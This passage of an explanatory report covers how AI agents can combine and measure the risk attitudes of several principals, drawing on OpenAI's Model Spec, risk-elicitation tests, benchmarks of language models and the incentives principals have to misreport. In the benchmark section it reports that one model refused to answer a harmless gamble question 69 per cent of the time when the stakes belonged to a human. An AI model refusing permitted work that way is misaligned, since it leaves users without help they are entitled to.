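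A strict ranking is costly when a small concession by the higher-ranked organisation would greatly help the other. Suppose both organisations experience the same result and the first ranks higher, so the agent puts 50 per cent at risk. Reducing the share to 49 per cent would cost the first organisation about 1.20 dollars a year and save the second about 118 dollars. A strictly lexicographic agent would refuse, because the two options are not quite tied for the first organisation.

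### Developers' rules that rank principals

Companies that build general-purpose models also rank the people who instruct those models, but mostly in a different way. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets out a chain of command. Fixed root rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, application developers' instructions, users' instructions, and finally guidelines that context can override even without an explicit instruction. When two instructions conflict, the one with higher authority prevails, or the later one if both have the same authority.

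OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. The revision kept the ranking of OpenAI, developers and users. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

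Under this kind of ranking, the lower-ranked principal's preferences can still affect the decision. A developer who runs an investment service might tell the agent never to put more than 40 per cent of a client's money at risk. A client with γ = 3, who would like 50 per cent, then gets 40, and a client with γ = 6 gets the 25 per cent they want. The risky share is the smaller of the client's preferred share and the developer's limit. It never falls when either party becomes more willing to take risks, and it does not depend on anyone's utility scale. OpenAI's rules cover instructions in general, and applying them to risk limits is an inference.

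One of OpenAI's own examples also uses a spending limit. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes how a model booking a business trip to London first proposes a budget of at most 4,000 dollars and a deadline of 24 hours. It must then stay within these limits even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. A budget limits how much an agent can lose without requiring it to estimate anyone's γ.

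Ranking principals helps less when they have equal standing, as two spouses or the members of a team might. In the example, both organisations could instruct the agent as users, with one asking for 50 per cent at risk and the other then asking for 25. The rule that later instructions prevail would lead to 25, or to 50 if they had spoken in the opposite order. This rule works well when one person has changed their mind, but when two people disagree it favours whoever speaks last.

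It could also undo agreements to share risk. If the contract fails, the first organisation receives 160,700 dollars under the efficient division but would receive 170,000 under an equal split. If it can then tell the agent to split the money equally, the second organisation loses the protection that made it willing to bid. Mowshowitz raises a similar problem for a single user who asks the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. OpenAI's rule lets the user cancel the request later, after a check, and Mowshowitz argues that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. Under a chain of command, the organisations could bind themselves by having the developer write their agreed division into the application's instructions, where neither could change it alone.

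The 2026 revision also warns against a model that privately decides what someone really wants. An agent that estimates two values of γ, averages them and invests accordingly comes close to doing this, since its principals may never learn which weights and reference level it used. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports a simpler example from OpenAI, in which a model helps someone compare job offers. The model may take into account that the person once said they wanted predictable hours, as long as it makes this assumption visible and lets the person correct it. The agent that manages the two organisations' fund could likewise tell them that it proposes to put 33.3 per cent at risk, that this gives them equal weight at 200,000 dollars each, and that the share would rise to 45 per cent if their money doubled.

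## Learning each principal's risk attitude and handling misreports

The agent that manages the two organisations' fund needs to know their values of γ, 3 and 6, before it can combine their attitudes to risk. It can't observe γ directly, so it has to infer it from the principals' answers to test questions, what they say about themselves, or what they have done with their own money. These methods often give different values, and principals who know how the agent will use their answers may have a reason to distort them.

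### From a switching point to a range for γ

Charles Holt and Susan Laury published the best-known test of a person's attitude to risk in 2002. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) discusses it as one way for an AI agent to learn how its user feels about risk. The test is a list of ten choices between a safer gamble, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. In both gambles, the chance of the higher payoff is 10 per cent in the first row and rises by 10 points per row to 100 per cent in the last. A risk-neutral person chooses the safer gamble in the first four rows and then switches to the riskier one, while more cautious people switch later.

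If p is the chance of the higher payoff, a CRRA person is indifferent between the two gambles when

p × 2^(1−γ) + (1−p) × 1.6^(1−γ) = p × 3.85^(1−γ) + (1−p) × 0.1^(1−γ).

The solution is γ = 0.41 at p = 0.6 and γ = 0.68 at p = 0.7. Someone who takes the safer gamble in the first six rows and the riskier one from the seventh on therefore has a γ between 0.41 and 0.68.

| Number of safe choices | Range for γ |
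|---|---|
| 4 | −0.14 to 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 |
| 9 | above 1.37 |

The list doesn't separate the two organisations, because anyone with a γ above 1.37 makes nine safe choices. An extra row would not help much, because few people can judge the odds it would need. A person with γ = 3 accepts the riskier gamble only if the chance of getting 0.10 is below about 1 in 550, and a person with γ = 6 only if it is below about 1 in 3 million. A list of sure amounts to compare with a coin toss works better. A toss between 50 and 10 is worth 13.87 to someone with γ = 3 and 11.49 to someone with γ = 6. A person who prefers a sure 14 to the toss, but prefers the toss to a sure 13.50, has a γ between 2.9 and 3.2.

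Surveys use shorter questions. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked Germans to imagine winning 100,000 euros and being able to invest part of it, in steps of 20,000, in an asset that is equally likely to double or halve in two years. If x counts only the prize, someone who invests 20,000 has a γ between about 1.6 and 4.9, and someone who invests nothing has a higher γ. This question alone separates the two organisations, but it gives the same result for a γ of 2 and a γ of 4. The survey also asked people to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, but that rating can't be converted into γ.

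An agent with access to a principal's accounts could use past investments instead. In the earlier example, a principal who holds 25 per cent in the risky asset has γ = 6. But this assumes the principal expects an excess return of 6 percentage points. If they expect only 3 points, the same holding implies γ = 3.

### Why measurements disagree

Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious with real payoffs than with hypothetical ones, and that larger stakes made them more cautious only when the payoffs were real. In a 2014 review, they concluded that different methods give different estimates of γ and rank the same people in different orders. Changing the method can therefore change which member of a group has the median γ. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that people are more cautious when selling gambles than when buying them, and that someone who takes chances with flights may take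 none with a pension.

In the German survey, people's answers about risk in different areas of life, such as driving, health and money, correlated at around 0.5, and one common factor explained about 60 per cent of the variation. People do seem to have a general attitude to risk, but it leaves much of what they do in any one area unexplained.

Some gambles are also poor tests of risk aversion. Suppose an agent watches how often a principal picks a coin toss between 50 and 10 over a gamble that pays 10 half the time and otherwise 20 or 80 with equal chance. Both average 30, but the second is riskier, so every risk-averse person prefers the toss. The gap between the two certainty equivalents is 1.8 for γ = 0.5, 2.4 for γ = 1, 1.4 for γ = 2 and 0.2 for γ = 4. It shrinks at high γ because a very cautious person cares almost only about the 10, which both gambles pay half the time. If people make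 more mistakes when the gap is small, a fairly bold person and a fairly cautious one can pick the toss equally often.

In *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, Keffert and Schweizer (2024) attribute this more to the choice of gambles than to the statistical model. They show that choices between a sure amount and a gamble avoid the problem, as does Holt and Laury's list for CRRA members, provided the researcher measures strength of preference as a risk premium. In the usual expected-utility model, the assumed size of people's errors matters a great deal. When they gave everyone errors of the same size, the estimates of γ bunched in a narrow range.

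### When no single γ fits

A more basic difficulty is that many people do not follow expected utility theory. In one Allais problem, for example, most people prefer a sure 1 million dollars to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of 1 million, a 10 per cent chance of 5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of 5 million to an 11 per cent chance of 1 million. Both choices come down to whether to swap an 11 per cent chance of 1 million for a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, so no utility function can explain refusing the swap in the first choice and accepting it in the second.

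Clatterbuck and colleagues describe three alternatives. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a person starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible gain in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose r(p) = p² and u(x) = √x, scaled so that a million has a utility of 1. The sure million then has a value of 1 and the first gamble 0.992. The 10 per cent chance of 5 million is worth 0.022 and the 11 per cent chance of 1 million 0.012, so this person makes both of the common choices.

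Weighted-linear utility, which Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Williamson defend, gives extra weight to bad outcomes according to their size, not their rank. Prospect theory measures gains and losses from a reference point and gives losses more weight. In an experiment by its founders, Tversky and Kahneman, 72 per cent of subjects chose the safer of two plans against an epidemic when they read how many people each would save. When other subjects read how many would die under the same plans, 78 per cent chose the riskier one.

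An agent that assumes CRRA can badly misjudge such people. Suppose a principal has u(x) = x and r(p) = p². They value a toss between 50 and 10 at 10 + 0.25 × 40 = 20, so the agent would infer a γ of 1.35. The same principal values a toss between 31 and 29 at 29.5, which implies a γ of about 36. An agent that learned γ from the large toss would therefore accept many small gambles that this principal would refuse. Harsanyi's theorem also does not justify adding this principal's values to anyone else's, because it assumes that every member follows expected utility theory.

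### Whether an agent should copy its user

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that an agent needs to know its user's attitude to risk as well as the user's goals and the odds. In their example, Nate and Kate both much prefer a new restaurant that takes no bookings to a mediocre one that does, and they agree that the chance of getting a table at the new one is 50 per cent. Nate would try the new restaurant and Kate would book the other, so an assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds could not serve both well.

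How closely an agent should follow its user's risk attitude depends on why risk attitudes matter. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. If caution is only a means of getting money, the client has lost nothing. If the client also cares about not being exposed to such risks, the adviser has harmed them. The first view allows an agent that works more like an off-the-shelf tool, with a risk level chosen by its developer, while the second supports an agent that acts as a proxy and copies its user. Clatterbuck and colleagues mostly favour tools, offered as a menu like the model portfolios of a pension plan. In one such menu, 10,000 dollars invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to about 390,000 in a portfolio with 30 per cent in stocks, with a worst loss of 14 per cent, and to about 892,000 in one with 80 per cent in stocks, with a worst loss of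 44 per cent.

They pair each way of training an agent with a kind of evidence. An agent can imitate what users have done, follow a written description of their attitude, or learn a reward function from their choices between gambles. They advise against relying on hypothetical gambles because people's answers are so unstable. They propose starting with the question that asks users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and sorting users into five classes. An AI travel agent would get the most cautious class to the airport six hours before an international flight, the middle class three hours before and the boldest class one hour before. It could then adjust to feedback, but would not apply what it learned about flights to the user's investments. These classes are enough to find a group's median member, but a weighted sum of utilities requires a numerical γ for each person.

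### Developers' responsibility and cautious defaults

Clatterbuck and colleagues hold that people share responsibility for what an agent does, depending on how they designed and supervised it. They discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its software alerted the human driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, yet prosecutors charged only the driver. A developer who asks users to approve an agent's plan at the last moment may likewise escape legal liability while giving those users no real control.

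Developers therefore have a duty to test agents with different risk attitudes and to publish the results, such as how many flights each version misses. They may also need to rule out some attitudes, such as that of an investor who puts all their savings into lottery tickets. Agents can also harm people who don't use them. If many bold agents enter a market, cautious people may have to take more risk than they want just to keep up.

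When a developer does not know a user's attitude to risk, Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious reasonable one. For example, a driver can fix broken seatbelts without asking the passengers, even if this makes everyone late, but needs their permission to drive with the belts broken. For a group, this rule means following its most cautious reasonable member. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that missing a gain can be as real a harm as suffering a loss. In their view, treating losses as worse already assumes a strong aversion to risk, so the default depends on the developer's own attitude.

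Jensen and Nielsen find that investors lose far more from too much risk than from too little. This is another argument for caution, and it holds even when missed gains are counted in full. An agent that assumes a γ of 3 costs the organisation with γ = 6 the equivalent of 1,500 dollars a year, while one that assumes a γ of 12 costs it only 375. When an estimate could be wrong by the same factor in either direction, it is better to err towards a high γ. This supports a moderately cautious default, though not the most cautious reasonable one.

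### The attitudes that language models bring

An agent without instructions about risk defaults to the risk attitude of its underlying model. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues at Rethink Priorities, the research organisation where Clatterbuck also works, measured these attitudes in nine language models in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (2026). The models chose between sure amounts and even chances of two payoffs. In one test, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average payoff, which ranged from 10 dollars to 10 million. The table gives approximate discounts (the percentage by which a model's certainty equivalent fell below the average payoff) and the γ that each discount implies.

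| Model | Discount at 10 dollars | Implied γ | Discount at 10 million dollars | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0 | 8% | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 0.4 | 15% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 0.7 | 24% | 1.9 |

A CRRA chooser would apply the same discount at every scale. These models' discounts change with scale, so none of them has a constant γ. A user who tries an agent with small sums will find it more cautious with large ones. Even at 10 million dollars, all four are less risk-averse than an investor with γ = 3.

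The models also differed in how they chose for others. With a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.6 when it played for itself and 7.8 when it played for a human. Opus 5's fell from 9.1 to 8.0. Four of the nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, did not clearly distinguish between themselves, a human and another AI system. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models mostly calculate the average payoff of each option and choose the one with the higher average. This makes them predictable but almost risk-neutral, even in stories about medicine or farming. The main exception for most models was a story about a teachers' pension fund, in which they became more cautious. Opus 5 was cautious in more of the stories, and its answers varied more with how the question was put. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to answer 69 per cent of the time when the tokens were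 for a human.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse, to different degrees. Their results probably differ from Mikaelson and colleagues' because of the task. Buchanan and Foster asked the models to choose between portfolios, the kind of question that made other models cautious too, and required single-token answers, which left no room to write out a calculation. Older GPT models in Mikaelson and colleagues' tests were also more cautious when they had to answer at once.

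Buchanan and Foster could measure the strength of some models' preferences directly. A language model gives every possible next token a score and picks tokens with probabilities proportional to e^(score/temperature), where the temperature sets how random the choice is. This is the formula of the standard random utility model, with the scores as utilities. The models almost never chose a portfolio that was worse in every respect. But moving an option within the menu, or adding a third one that nobody should want, changed how strongly they preferred one portfolio to another. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that most models still keep their risk attitudes relative to one another across very different tasks.

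Developers can change these attitudes. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to several target levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. Their utility function is linear in the risk-aversion parameter, which avoids the reversals that CRRA causes in random utility models. Finding the right target for a particular user is harder. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared CRRA estimates for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, with those for four survey samples. The models captured cultural differences poorly, and the language of the prompt affected the results. Both models are now old, and matching a population's average is easier than matching one person.

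A model may judge a gamble correctly but not act on that judgment. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), models played a game in which six players lose their savings with some probability unless they pay enough into a common pool. Several models could identify which strategy paid more at each level of risk, but they contributed about the same amount at every level. A developer who sets an agent's γ should therefore check it against the agent's behavior.

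### Errors in a rule that is not monotone

Suppose the agent adds utilities on a scale fixed at 200,000 dollars, and each organisation's half of the fund has grown to 400,000 dollars. The first organisation has γ = 3. The table shows how the risky share depends on the second organisation's γ, both under this rule and under a simple average of the two γs.

| Second organisation's γ | Share at risk, sum of utilities | Share at risk, average γ |
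|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45.0% | 42.9% |
| 5 | 44.1% | 37.5% |
| 6 | 45.0% | 33.3% |
| 8 | 47.6% | 27.3% |
| 10 | 49.1% | 23.1% |

If the agent can only establish that the second organisation's γ is between 4 and 6, this uncertainty hardly affects its decision when it adds utilities, but moves the risky share by almost 10 percentage points when it averages the γs. Adding utilities is less sensitive to errors because, at this level of wealth, it gives the second organisation very little weight.

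As in the earlier example of a couple, one portfolio can fit two values of a member's γ. An auditor who sees 45 per cent of the portfolio at risk, or a second agent trained on the first agent's decisions, cannot tell whether the second organisation's γ is 4 or 6. More data from the same level of wealth would not help, however precise, but a decision made when each organisation has 200,000 dollars would, because the share at risk would then be 43 per cent if γ is 4 and 33 per cent if it is 6.

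### Principals who exaggerate

A principal gains by exaggerating when the agent averages reports. Suppose each organisation has 200,000 dollars again, both experience the same result, and the agent averages the γs they report. If both are honest, the average is 4.5 and the agent puts 33.3 per cent at risk. By reporting 9 instead of 6, the second organisation raises the average to 6 and gets the 25 per cent it wants. The first can respond by reporting a lower γ. They end up reporting opposite extremes, so the outcome depends on the range the agent accepts. If it accepts any γ from 1 to 10, they report 1 and 10, and the share at risk is 27 per cent. If the agent instead averages preferred shares and accepts anything from 0 to 100 per cent, they report 100 and 0, and the share is 50 per cent, exactly what the first organisation wants.

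Under the sum of utilities, exaggeration can backfire. At 400,000 dollars each, the second organisation would raise the risky share from 45 to 49 per cent by claiming a γ of 10. Its best lie is to understate its caution by reporting a γ of about 4.85, which lowers the share to 44.1 per cent and is worth about 170 dollars a year to it. The first organisation can get exactly 50 per cent by reporting 2.7. Principals who do not know the agent's scale cannot tell which way to lie, but their ignorance is a poor safeguard, since honestly reporting a change in attitude can backfire in the same way.

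With CRRA members, using the median request removes the incentive to misreport. In the earlier example of three members who want 100, 50 and 25 per cent, the most cautious one changes nothing by asking for 0, and gets a worse result for itself by asking for more than 50. Two requests have no middle value, but the designer can add a fixed third value, such as 33 per cent. If the two organisations want 50 and 25 per cent, the median is then 33, and neither can move it closer to its own ideal by misreporting. If the fixed value is 0, the median is always the more cautious member's request. This is the same result as under Buchak's principle, so that principle gives no reason to lie either.

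Efficient division creates different incentives, which depend on whether the risk has a market price. If each organisation bears only the market risk that matches its own report, a false report just gives it the wrong portfolio. But a contract like the one in the earlier bidding example has no market price, and an organisation can get better terms by overstating its risk aversion. With honest reports, the bid is worth 205,400 dollars to the first organisation and 200,100 to the second. If the second reports a γ of 10 instead of its true γ of 6, the agent gives it more when the contract fails and less when it succeeds. The bid is then worth 202,500 to the second organisation, judged by its true γ, and 201,200 to the first. Both still prefer bidding to declining, so the first organisation's response would not expose the lie.

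### Misstated exposure and beliefs

Economists have studied misreporting in risk-sharing mainly for information other than risk attitudes. In Anthropelos (2012), *The Effect of Market Power on Risk-Sharing*, a few agents with risky portfolios agree to an efficient division of whatever portfolios they report. Each agent cares only about the mean and variance of what they end up with. Truthful reporting is never an agent's best response unless there is nothing to share. Each agent reports only part of their own risk and claims to be exposed to some of the others' risk.

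If n agents are equally risk-averse and trade standard securities, these misreports leave prices unchanged but reduce the volume of trade by a fraction 1/n. Suppose two insurers, one covering fires and the other storms, hold independent risks of the same size. Efficient sharing would have them swap half of their business, which would halve the variance each bears. With the misreports they swap only a quarter, which reduces the variance by 37.5 per cent, so a quarter of the benefit is lost. In general, if every trade shrinks by 1/n, the fraction of the benefit lost is 1/n², or 1 per cent with ten agents. The loss shrinks towards zero as the group grows, because each report then has little effect.

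Agents who are sufficiently less risk-averse than the others gain from the game by exploiting the others' stronger need for insurance, although the total benefit falls. Anthropelos and Kardaras (2014), in *Equilibrium in Risk-Sharing Games*, find a similar result when agents with exponential utility misstate their beliefs about the probabilities. Very risk-tolerant agents gain, and two agents who are both close to risk-neutral exchange half the efficient amount.

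In both games everyone's risk aversion is known, so the results apply only partly to principals who misstate γ. They show that an efficient sharing rule does not produce honest reports, and that small groups can lose the most. However, the advantage of the less risk-averse depends on agents being free to report any risky portfolio. Anthropelos gives an example in which agents can choose only how much of their true portfolio to share, and the less risk-averse are then not guaranteed an advantage. A principal who misstates γ is similarly restricted, since they can change only one number, and in the bidding example the cautious organisation gains.
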